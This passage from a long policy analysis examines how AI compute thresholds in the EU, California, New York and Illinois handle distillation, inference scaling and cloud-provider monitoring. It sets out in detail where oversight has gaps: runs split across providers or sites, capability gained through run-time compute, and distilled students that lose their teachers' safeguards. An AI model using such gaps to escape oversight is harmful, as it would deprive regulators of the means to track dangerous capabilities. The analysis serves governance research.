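Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, argues that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips and that the controls therefore limit it. The arithmetic only partly supports this. The teacher runs on chips its owner provides, and a thousand H100s could train the student on 80 billion tokens in about a day. The controls would affect the student's pre-training more, along with any reinforcement learning on tasks the teacher generated.

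### How the rules count linked models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) deal with most of these questions directly. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines keep the Act's broad counting method but add a list of exceptions. New York and Illinois share California's much shorter definition, which starts from the "original training run" and adds later modifications.

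| Computation | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model itself | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including data the developer throws away | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | No | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate reward model | No | Not mentioned |
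| Earlier training of weights that the model reuses | Yes | Yes, as the "original training run" |

In the worked example, the student's European total is 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under half the threshold of 10^25. If the developer had the teacher write four times as much text and kept the best quarter, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^25, and the stricter duties would apply. If the text were already public, the total would be 6 × 10^23. The Commission exempts such text because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That is a fair practical reason, but the student would be just as capable whether or not the text was public.

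A developer using a competitor's model may not know how large that model is, but the guidelines ask for an estimate that is accurate to within 30 per cent in the developer's best judgment. If the teacher in the example had 2 trillion parameters instead of 1 trillion, the student's total would almost double, to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

A distilled model's reporting duties may also depend on who does the distilling. The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as versions of the same model, and lists distillation among the techniques that make such a broad definition necessary. On that reading, a company's distilled version of its own model would share the original's duties. If a different company trained an identical student on the original's outputs, the student would be a new model, and its compute total would leave out the original's training. The guidelines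 don't explain how the two passages fit together, so the claim about a company distilling its own model is an interpretation.

As a rule of thumb, the Commission gives a developer's duties to anyone who modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, over thirty times what fine-tuning typically takes. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier neither knows nor can estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead.

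The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it says is meant mainly for the future. It chose a third because it expects that much compute to change a model significantly. But as Epoch AI points out, some kinds of later training add far more capability per FLOP than pre-training does, so a modification could be important even if it used much less than a third.

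New York briefly had a rule aimed at distillation. A 2025 State Senate version of the bill defined "knowledge distillation" as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

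At the price used earlier, about $520 million for 10^26 FLOP, training the example student would cost about $3 million and generating its text about $21 million. The act would therefore have covered the student only if the cost of generating the text counted toward the $5 million threshold. The act also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute in total. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 removed the distillation rule when they brought the act into line with California's law.

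The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't make clear whether generating training data is part of the "original training run". When a company reuses weights, the model's compute total includes the earlier training, but the Act defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. That definition seems to exclude a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's large model. Cooley still advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. A draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts compute the same way.

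### Whether the teacher stays visible

Distillation requires a teacher model that already exists, so Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument about better algorithms extends to it. A new capability should still appear first at a company that spends heavily on compute, where officials can see it. Epoch AI also expects this pattern to continue.

The evidence from 2026 mostly fits. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, which indicates that it was following Anthropic. In the worked example, the teacher's training compute is above every threshold in force. The European guidelines expect its developer to estimate that compute before pre-training begins, so the duty to notify the Commission can apply from then. Officials could therefore know about the teacher months before a student model exists.

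The agencies report, however, that the Chinese companies try to take the best features of each American model, so a student with several teachers might be better overall than any of them. Reinforcement learning could then give it an ability that no teacher had. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies describe a case of this.

A more immediate weakness is that the teacher model may not exceed the threshold. Anthropic's December statement about its training compute suggests that some of the models others want to copy fall outside the American definition of a frontier model.

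If a company keeps a large teacher for internal use and sells only a student below 10^26 FLOP, New York's law may not require a public report on either, unless the student counts as a substantially modified version of the teacher. A large enough company would still send the state regular summaries of the risks from using the teacher internally. But the duty to report safety incidents applies only to frontier models, so an accident involving the student might go unreported. The Illinois draft encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

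A compute report on the teacher model still gives officials a useful early warning, but very little information about where the capability goes next. It wouldn't show how many students exist, who owns them or whether they refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of this, but the argument is plausible because a student trained on the teacher's coding answers may get no examples of refusals. The student's developer would have to add safeguards separately.

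Ansari likewise regards training thresholds as a useful first filter that doesn't govern what happens once a model exists. The records of the company running the teacher model are more informative about that stage. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and no report on training compute would have revealed the campaign. These records also have gaps. Martindale describes buying other people's conversations with a model as much harder to stop than direct requests. If the teacher is an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can distil it without sending requests to its developer.

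## What happens when capability comes from computing at run time

Users can get better answers from a model, without further training, by letting it do more computing on each question. This is called inference scaling. However much the answers improve, the model's training compute stays the same, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't capture the gain.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more agents

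The most common method is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made this kind of "reasoning model" well known. Computing grows with the number of tokens a model writes, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take roughly 100 times as much computing as a 1,000-token answer. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a chart published by OpenAI shows o1's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rising from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent with 100 times more inference compute.

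A model can also attempt the same problem many times, after which a program or another model picks the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt nearly always fails, but a hundred attempts will include a correct one 87 per cent of the time. This helps only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against its tests, but there's no such check for a business plan.

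Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools, further multiply the compute used at run time. A developer can split a job between many copies of a model, each of which reasons at length. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that one task can involve hundreds of calls to a model and that inference can add up to far more compute than the model's training. This is true of all tasks combined, but a single task is unlikely to use that much. For example, if a model with 400 billion parameters was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a task that takes 500 calls of 10,000 tokens each would use 4 × 10^18 FLOP, and about nine million such tasks would equal the training compute.

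### Ord's argument

The best-known case that inference scaling threatens compute thresholds is the philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published in February 2025 and revised that October. In both versions, Ord argues that the consequences depend on whether companies use the extra inference compute to answer users or to train new models.

Suppose developers use additional compute to answer users, while pre-training grows slowly or not at all. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, might then use 10,000 times as much inference compute and perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold. Its training compute would still be below both thresholds. Users can also choose how much compute to use on each question, so someone could reserve a 100,000-fold increase for a few important problems. Ord thought that OpenAI's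 deep research tool, which used the reasoning model o3, might already outperform a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, despite falling below California's threshold.

Some effects of this shift would make AI easier to govern. A company that uses 100 times as much computing on each answer can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model on the same chips, so a new model would change the world less abruptly. Stolen or published weights would also be worth less to anyone who couldn't afford to run them on a large scale. But the October version adds that someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions, and that inference scaling increases the number of models that could provide them.

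The two versions differ most in their conclusions. In February, Ord wrote that inference scaling in deployment would "derail" governance through training thresholds. In the October version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) wrote only that it could "potentially undermine" the thresholds, and that this was not necessarily a reason to abandon them. Both versions use the example of the 10^24 model. The later one adds that heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

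The October conclusion is easier to defend because a threshold could miss many models that become dangerous with enough inference and still catch the leading ones. Stalled pre-training also looks less likely than it did in 2025, since METR found that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

### How much inference replaces how much training

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared several techniques for trading between training and inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can reduce training compute about tenfold. In exchange, a developer has to use roughly 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

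Ord's February essay suggests a formula of the same kind:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

By this formula, ten times more inference is equivalent to about five times more pre-training. Using 10,000 times more inference, as in Ord's example, is equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training. That raises a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to the level of one trained with 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is slightly below his figure of 10^27 but still well above California's threshold.

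Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used public test results to estimate how much extra computing at run time makes up for less compute in training. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow of MIRI's technical governance team, with Barnett as mentor. In one comparison, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 output tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score.

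The post describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but 1.6 million is only 14.4 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders. The error makes inference look like a poorer substitute for training than the data suggest, so correcting it slightly weakens the post's generally reassuring conclusion about thresholds.

| Estimate | Orders of inference per order of training saved | Extra inference for a 10^24 FLOP model to match a 10^25 one | Extra inference to match a 10^26 one |
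|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 1 | 10× | 100× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, recalculated | 1.16 | 14× | 210× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as published | 1.4 | 25× | 630× |
| Ord's formula | 1.43 | 27× | 720× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end | 2 | 100× | 10,000× |

The last column assumes that the second tenfold saving costs as much as the first, which may be optimistic.

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison also counts tokens instead of FLOP. When developers scale up training most efficiently, ten times the compute means about three times as many parameters and three times as much data. If the models in the comparison followed that pattern, each token from the smaller ones would take about a third as much computing, and 14.4 times the tokens would mean about 4.6 times the FLOP. The result also comes from one score on one test, most of the training figures for closed models are estimates,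 and the comparison mixes models of different ages. It supports the general size of the earlier estimates but isn't precise enough to determine their second digit.

Companies also make the opposite trade. A company with many customers can train a smaller model on more text than would be most efficient, which makes every later answer cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 42 per cent a year relative to the most efficient size for their training compute. Training this way takes more compute for a given level of capability, so it makes popular models more likely to cross a threshold. Models built for a few users willing to pay for a lot of inference are the most likely to stay below one.

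### Where the trade stops working

Training compute and inference compute can replace each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Even within that range, the returns are logarithmic. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that the straight lines in companies' charts are misleading because the compute axis is logarithmic. If ten times the compute raises a score from 20 to 50 per cent, the next 30 points take a hundred times the original amount.

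Eventually, more inference compute stops raising a model's score. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, a million attempts will all fail. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in models from every half-year of releases, and the runs that used the most tokens often didn't get the best scores. But on most of the tests, newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. Ord points out that o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. The limit on inference scaling therefore rises as researchers find better methods.

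Models with more training compute generally scored higher at any given number of tokens, which is more reassuring for defenders of thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had used nine times the training compute and did better on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller model. But the smaller model gained more from extra tokens on tau2-bench, which tests agents.

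The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder tests. Each comparison uses only two settings per model, low and high effort, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But if the pattern holds, inference is a poor substitute for training when tasks are most difficult, and those tasks probably include much of what governments worry about.

Tasks whose answers are easy to check are an important exception. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that for these tasks, six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute could usefully replace three of training compute. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify but thought that hacking might, since an attacker can often find out quickly whether an attack works. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis doesn't cover repeated attempts, so it is least reassuring about the kind of misuse where models are already useful.

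DeepSeek-R1 is the usual example of a model that got around a threshold this way. According to Caparelli Piochi, it used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, about a third of the EU's threshold, and matched the performance that OpenAI reported for o1. This shows that a model below the threshold could equal one of the best models of its time. It is weaker evidence that computing at run time was the reason, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI has not published its training compute. Better algorithms may explain as much of the result as run-time computing does.

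### Inference inside training

The second branch of Ord's argument covers companies that use the extra inference to train better models. Reinforcement learning already works like this, because the model has to attempt a task before training can reward the attempt. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Writing the attempts therefore accounts for a quarter of the compute if a developer trains on all of them, and more than three quarters if it trains on only the best tenth.

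When capability comes from computing at run time, the line between training and use blurs, and Ansari warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on it. Cloud companies may also find it hard to tell whether a customer is training a model or using one.

xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, and Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning took about 10^26 FLOP. If so, counting only pre-training would have put Grok 4 near California's threshold, while the state's method, which counts both, would give about twice that.

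Ord thinks this effort improved Grok 4 only a little, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. In a later post, he compared the two halves of OpenAI's o1 chart. Using 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The second slope is roughly half the first, so Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

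Epoch AI advises caution about the 10,000 figure, because the chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axes, and better training methods may have improved the returns since. One newer method improved performance more than twice as fast as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1's training. Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't previously do with any amount of inference, but it agrees with Ord that this is largely because the models learn to make good use of longer outputs.

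If Ord is right, reinforcement learning can add a lot to a model's FLOP total but little to its capability, so the total will make some models look more advanced than they are. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that training a model to use more inference can take very little compute and still improve performance significantly. Both could be true if the first stretch of reinforcement learning brings most of the benefit. A developer could then stop early and get most of the benefit while keeping the FLOP total low.

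A company can also use a model that reasons at length to write training data for its next one. Ord thinks this would mainly let pre-training grow again, if a shortage of good text has been holding it back. A compute threshold would work fairly well in that case, because capability and training compute would rise together.

A faster version would repeat the process many times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead and choose better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the choices that the network and search made together, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle. After 72 hours, the system won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the combined system had a rating of 5,185,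 compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. DeepMind had used inference during training to give the finished network an ability that took very little compute to use.

Nobody has shown publicly that language models can improve themselves in the same way over many rounds. Ord lists several possible obstacles, including early plateaus and the need for ever larger models. Ruiloba Portilla considers this branch a more serious challenge to thresholds than the first, partly because the reasoning such training would use is quickly getting cheaper. The cost of running one set of tests at a fixed level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Falling costs make such training more feasible, but they don't show that any company has made it work.

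Under the EU's AI Act, the inference used in this kind of training counts towards a model's training compute and could push it over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate compute in advance, and the duty to notify can apply before release. Ord therefore probably goes too far when he argues that the Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market, so that a company could greatly improve an internal model without outsiders knowing. Still, a notice that a model will exceed the threshold wouldn't show how capable it had become after ten rounds of improvement.

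### What the law leaves out

None of the existing compute thresholds covers the inference a model uses after release. In September 2026, Ansari called inference the loophole that researchers have identified most clearly and the law has addressed least.

Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more inference than would normally be efficient. Only the last requires no additional training.

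The EU's rules do not mention inference when they set out which models they cover, but once the stricter duties apply, the code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to take it into account when they assess a model. A developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to consider what the model can do with a lot of inference, while one whose model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not, even if long reasoning makes the two models equally capable. The AI Office can extend the duty to the second model by designating it because of its capabilities. Ord notes that California's law has no similar route.

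Even when a developer tests a model, the result holds only for the amount of inference used. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of a cybersecurity agent whose underlying model falls below a compute threshold and passes a test for dangerous capabilities at a standard setting. With more inference, web access and a way to run code, the same model could repeatedly search for weaknesses and try attacks. Caparelli Piochi would require developers to declare the largest amount of reasoning a customer can buy per call and to test for dangerous capabilities at that level. This could work when a company runs the model itself, but nobody can set a maximum for downloaded weights. For those, the proposal asks only for disclosure in the model's documentation.

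*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of performance. Ord's February essay objects that if the threshold included inference, the law would regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

California's rules for revising its definitions also make this unlikely there. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the annual review has to aim for definitions that are predictable, simple and verifiable. A threshold based on actual use would do badly on all three. A developer can't know before release how long its customers will let a model reason, and may never find out if it publishes the weights.

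### Total compute

Defenders of compute-based policy can reply that inference needs chips too. If capability increasingly comes from running models, an official might learn more from a company's total compute than from the size of its largest training run.

A model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10^24 FLOP, needs 2 × 10^14 FLOP to produce a 1,000-token answer. Using 10,000 times as much inference, as in Ord's example, raises this to 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Serving a hundred million ordinary answers a day would take about 780 Nvidia H100 chips running at 30 per cent of their peak speed, while serving the same number with the extra inference would take about 7.8 million.

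No AI company had that many at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference that year. Capacity also seems scarce. *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla had found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. For now, only a company with a very large stock of chips can offer heavy inference to the public.

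These estimates support the reply. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, but anyone who looked at total compute would have noticed the company. The figures are imprecise, however. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

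The reply fails when someone needs only a few answers. One enhanced answer from the model above would take less than two hours on one H100 and cost about $10 at the rental price used earlier, so a hundred would cost about $1,000. A register of large clusters would not record such small-scale use, which might be all that someone designing a pathogen needs. Total compute is therefore a better guide to uses that require scale, such as automating a large part of a country's office work, than to rare and extreme misuse.

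The demand for chips may also be temporary. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. If costs keep falling five- to tenfold a year, a capability that at first takes 10,000 times the usual inference would, within four to six years, cost no more than an ordinary answer did at the start. Epoch AI cautions that test scores may exaggerate the trend, because distilled models do disproportionately well on them.

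Officials who count chips would also have to allow for how much more each chip can do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

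## What cloud providers can and cannot see

Officials who want to know who is using large numbers of AI chips could ask the companies that rent them out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) sets out the first full plan for this. Cloud providers would protect customers' models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, check what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules.

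The records would mainly give governments information, and cutting off customers would give them control. Checking customers' statements could also make compute triggers more reliable. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. A cloud provider's bills would at least give officials a second figure to compare with the developer's.

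### What the records show

Most of the necessary data already exists, because providers use it to bill customers and keep their machines running.

| Record | What it can show | Do providers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Yes |
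| Activity inside each machine | A closer count of operations | Some do |
| Code, training data, the model itself | What the customer is building | No |

Heim and colleagues suggest checking the identity of customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model, as banks do with high-risk clients. The checks would include finding out who ultimately owns the company.

Chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours rented) give only an upper limit on a customer's training compute, because the customer may have split the chips between several jobs or left some idle. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. The provider wouldn't need to look at any code or data.

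Usage patterns can help distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange updates to its parameters. They stay busy at a fairly steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between machines and little to or from the internet. A company that serves a model to the public usually runs many separate copies, which take questions from users and return answers all day. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers and found that they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

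It is less certain how accurately a provider could classify workloads. Researchers trained classifiers on an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, and reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warn that commercial data centres are more varied than this setup, in which the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Recognising model designs is also a different task from distinguishing a very large training run from large-scale inference. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work.

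Heim and colleagues would therefore combine a classifier with other checks. The provider would verify the customer's identity and ask what the chips were for, and software would compare the answer with the pattern of use. Staff would follow up if the result was unclear.

A provider can't tell which data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing confidential files. Some newer chips have protected areas that might let a customer prove one such fact while keeping everything else secret, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested this for monitoring AI. A provider can infer from its records that a customer probably trained a large model, but not what the model can do.

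### 38,000 chips or 380

The number of chips needed for a training run is:

chips = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a developer achieves in practice. An Nvidia H100 with a peak of 990 trillion operations per second, running at 34 per cent utilisation for 90 days, does about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | Power, without cooling | Rent at $5.60 per chip-hour |
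|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 38,000 | 48 megawatts | $460 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,800 | 4.8 megawatts | $46 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 380 | 0.5 megawatts | $4.6 million |

Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching the 10^26 threshold would take about 60,000 H100s, with the same time and utilisation. By the calculation here, 60,000 chips would reach about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer would need fewer of the newer, faster chips, but a 10^26 run would still take a hundred times as many as a 10^24 run.

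A provider would almost certainly notice a customer who wants 38,000 linked chips for three months, because it would have to reserve a large part of a data centre and negotiate a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Very few customers rent on that scale, so the provider could investigate all of them.

A customer with 380 chips looks much more ordinary. The policy writer Dean Ball noted in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) that most universities have a few hundred at best. A company might use that many to fine-tune a model, run a customer-service chatbot or do scientific simulations. Power use alone doesn't show for certain what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which averages only 150 kilowatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring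 would misidentify other work as AI training.

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a capability tenfold each year, a run that takes 38,000 chips today would take 380 in two years. The provider would still record the run accurately, but it would no longer stand out.

### What governments have required since 2024

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have turned part of this plan into law. Providers would have had to report a foreign customer's training run if they had "knowledge" of it. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness that a run was highly probable, so a provider couldn't avoid the duty by not looking. Public comment closed in April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. Heim and colleagues also wanted checks on domestic developers, which the proposal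 left out.

Export controls have since created a stronger duty to check customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners in those places. The bureau had treated cloud computing as outside export controls since 2009, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

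Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the utilisation used above, they would take about 45 days to do 10^24 FLOP and more than 12 years to do 10^26. The rule therefore covers much smaller users than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but only those with links to the listed countries.

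The rule depends on how much computing power a customer can use, not on the size of any training run, so better algorithms don't immediately make it irrelevant. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. A data centre that relies on the exemption will need some evidence of what its customer is running, even if only the customer's own statement.

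The obstacles to broader monitoring are only partly technical. Ansari rates billing records and rough power monitoring as usable now, along with workload classification when customers cooperate. Identity checks are straightforward for a single provider but harder to coordinate across several. American law currently makes little use of these methods to learn about training runs.

### One very large run, or many small ones

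Cloud monitoring works best for one very large run. The provider knows the customer, can ask about the work before it starts, and can compare the answer with weeks of steady activity across thousands of chips. It can also revoke the customer's access if a regulator orders it to. Heim and colleagues propose that before a developer can use enough chips for such a run, it must show the provider proof that it has notified the government.

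Suppose a customer instead uses the same 38,000 chips for a hundred separate runs of 10^24 FLOP each. The bill is identical, but no model comes near an American threshold. A classifier might detect that the chips are exchanging data in small groups, or the customer might say so. Either way, officials would learn that a company is doing AI research on a very large scale, which is valuable to know about a leading developer that keeps each run below the threshold.

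If a hundred unrelated customers each do one of those runs, the provider sees a hundred ordinary accounts. It could investigate everyone who rents 380 chips, but it would then have to question many more businesses and universities, most of which pose no particular danger.

A provider's records cover only its own machines. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers find a secure way to compare records, though this raises concerns about commercial secrets and competition law. They also suggest that providers record how fast a customer is computing, as well as the total amount of computing, because the speed can reveal a large project even when one provider sees only part of it.

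Heim and colleagues argue that dividing a very large run between providers would be difficult. If the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models and each new generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each provider, and few companies can supply computing on that scale. This argument was reasonable in 2024, but it is weaker now that leading developers can improve their models without a tenfold increase in training compute.

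### Training spread over distant sites

Ball argued in October 2024 that training across several data centres could defeat compute-based monitoring, because a rule that checks customers only above a certain amount of compute at each facility would miss a run divided among many facilities. Developers have good reasons to train this way even without regulation. Finding two gigawatts of power in each of five places may be easier than finding ten in one. Smaller companies and universities could pool their chips, and Chinese developers could make better use of their limited supply.

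Training across sites is difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters, and over long distances the speed of light delays those exchanges. Ball didn't know how many sites a developer could use, how far apart they could be, or whether the method would work across data centres with different owners. He thought it unlikely that training would go as far as using personal devices lent by millions of people.

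Large companies now openly train models across multiple sites. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had trained the model across several data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used more than 10^26 FLOP, so it appears to be among the largest multi-site runs that a developer has made public.

According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud provider can fairly easily detect a training run spread over its own data centres, because it sees the customer's activity at all of them. Detection is harder when the data centres have different owners. Ansari reports that workload classification becomes less accurate when customers spread training across providers.

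How much Ball's argument matters therefore depends on whether a rule counts compute by building or by customer. The 2023 executive order's provisional test for reporting foreign training runs required a large cluster in a single data centre, so it could have missed a run spread over several sites. But Ball was wrong to suggest that the Commerce Department's identity checks would probably have a compute threshold. The department proposed checking all foreign customers, and only the requirement to report training runs depended on compute.

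Later rules deal with part of the problem. The department's September 2024 reporting proposal dropped the condition that a cluster be in one data centre. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule counts "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network, together. That should make it harder for a large customer to go unnoticed just because its chips are in several buildings, but if different companies owned the buildings, officials would still need information from each owner.

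### Agents and heavy inference

The 380 H100s that could train a model with 10^24 FLOP in 90 days could instead run agents. A long agent task, with 500 calls to a large model, can take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, so at the same utilisation these chips could complete about 2,800 such tasks a day.

A provider could probably tell that this was inference and estimate its scale. Heim and colleagues think scale matters because it indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. But the provider couldn't tell whether the agents were answering customers' emails or looking for weaknesses in a power company's network, a difference that matters far more to officials than the number of chips.

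A cloud provider may not know whose tasks it is running. Its customer is often a company that sells access to a model, and that company's customers send the requests. Ansari points out that identity checks suit training because a few large customers commit to long jobs, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many written by other programs.

The company running the model is better placed to notice misuse, as Anthropic did when it traced the accounts that were distilling Claude. But monitoring individual questions intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording how many chips a developer rents. And if someone runs a downloaded model on a few rented chips, no model company is watching for misuse.

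Reinforcement learning makes workloads harder to classify because it mixes inference with training. As more capability comes from inference and reinforcement learning, cloud records should still show who has the most computing power, but they will be less reliable for determining what it is used for.

### Developers that own their data centres

A developer that trains on its own chips has no outside provider to monitor it. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI largely run their own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that these three had about half of the chips that the five largest American AI developers were using at the end of 2025. A law requiring every cloud company to monitor its customers could therefore miss much of the most advanced training, unless it also covered computing for a company's own use.

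Heim and colleagues would include internal use for this reason. But the provider would then be checking itself, and it gains nothing by reporting its own violations. A close partnership can create a similar conflict of interest. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic and also rents computing to it, so strict enforcement could hurt Amazon's investment.

Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protections, inspections, and a registry of chip sales that officials could compare with a company's reports. These measures would probably work better than asking a company to monitor itself, but they require a regulator with its own staff and powers. The government would then be auditing developers directly and would lose one of the main advantages of using cloud companies, which is that they already have the data and an independent view of their customers.

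Cloud monitoring is most useful for developers the government doesn't already know about. Officials already know that Google trains large models, but they might need a cloud provider to tell them about a new company that has just rented 10,000 chips.

### Privacy, false alarms and lost customers

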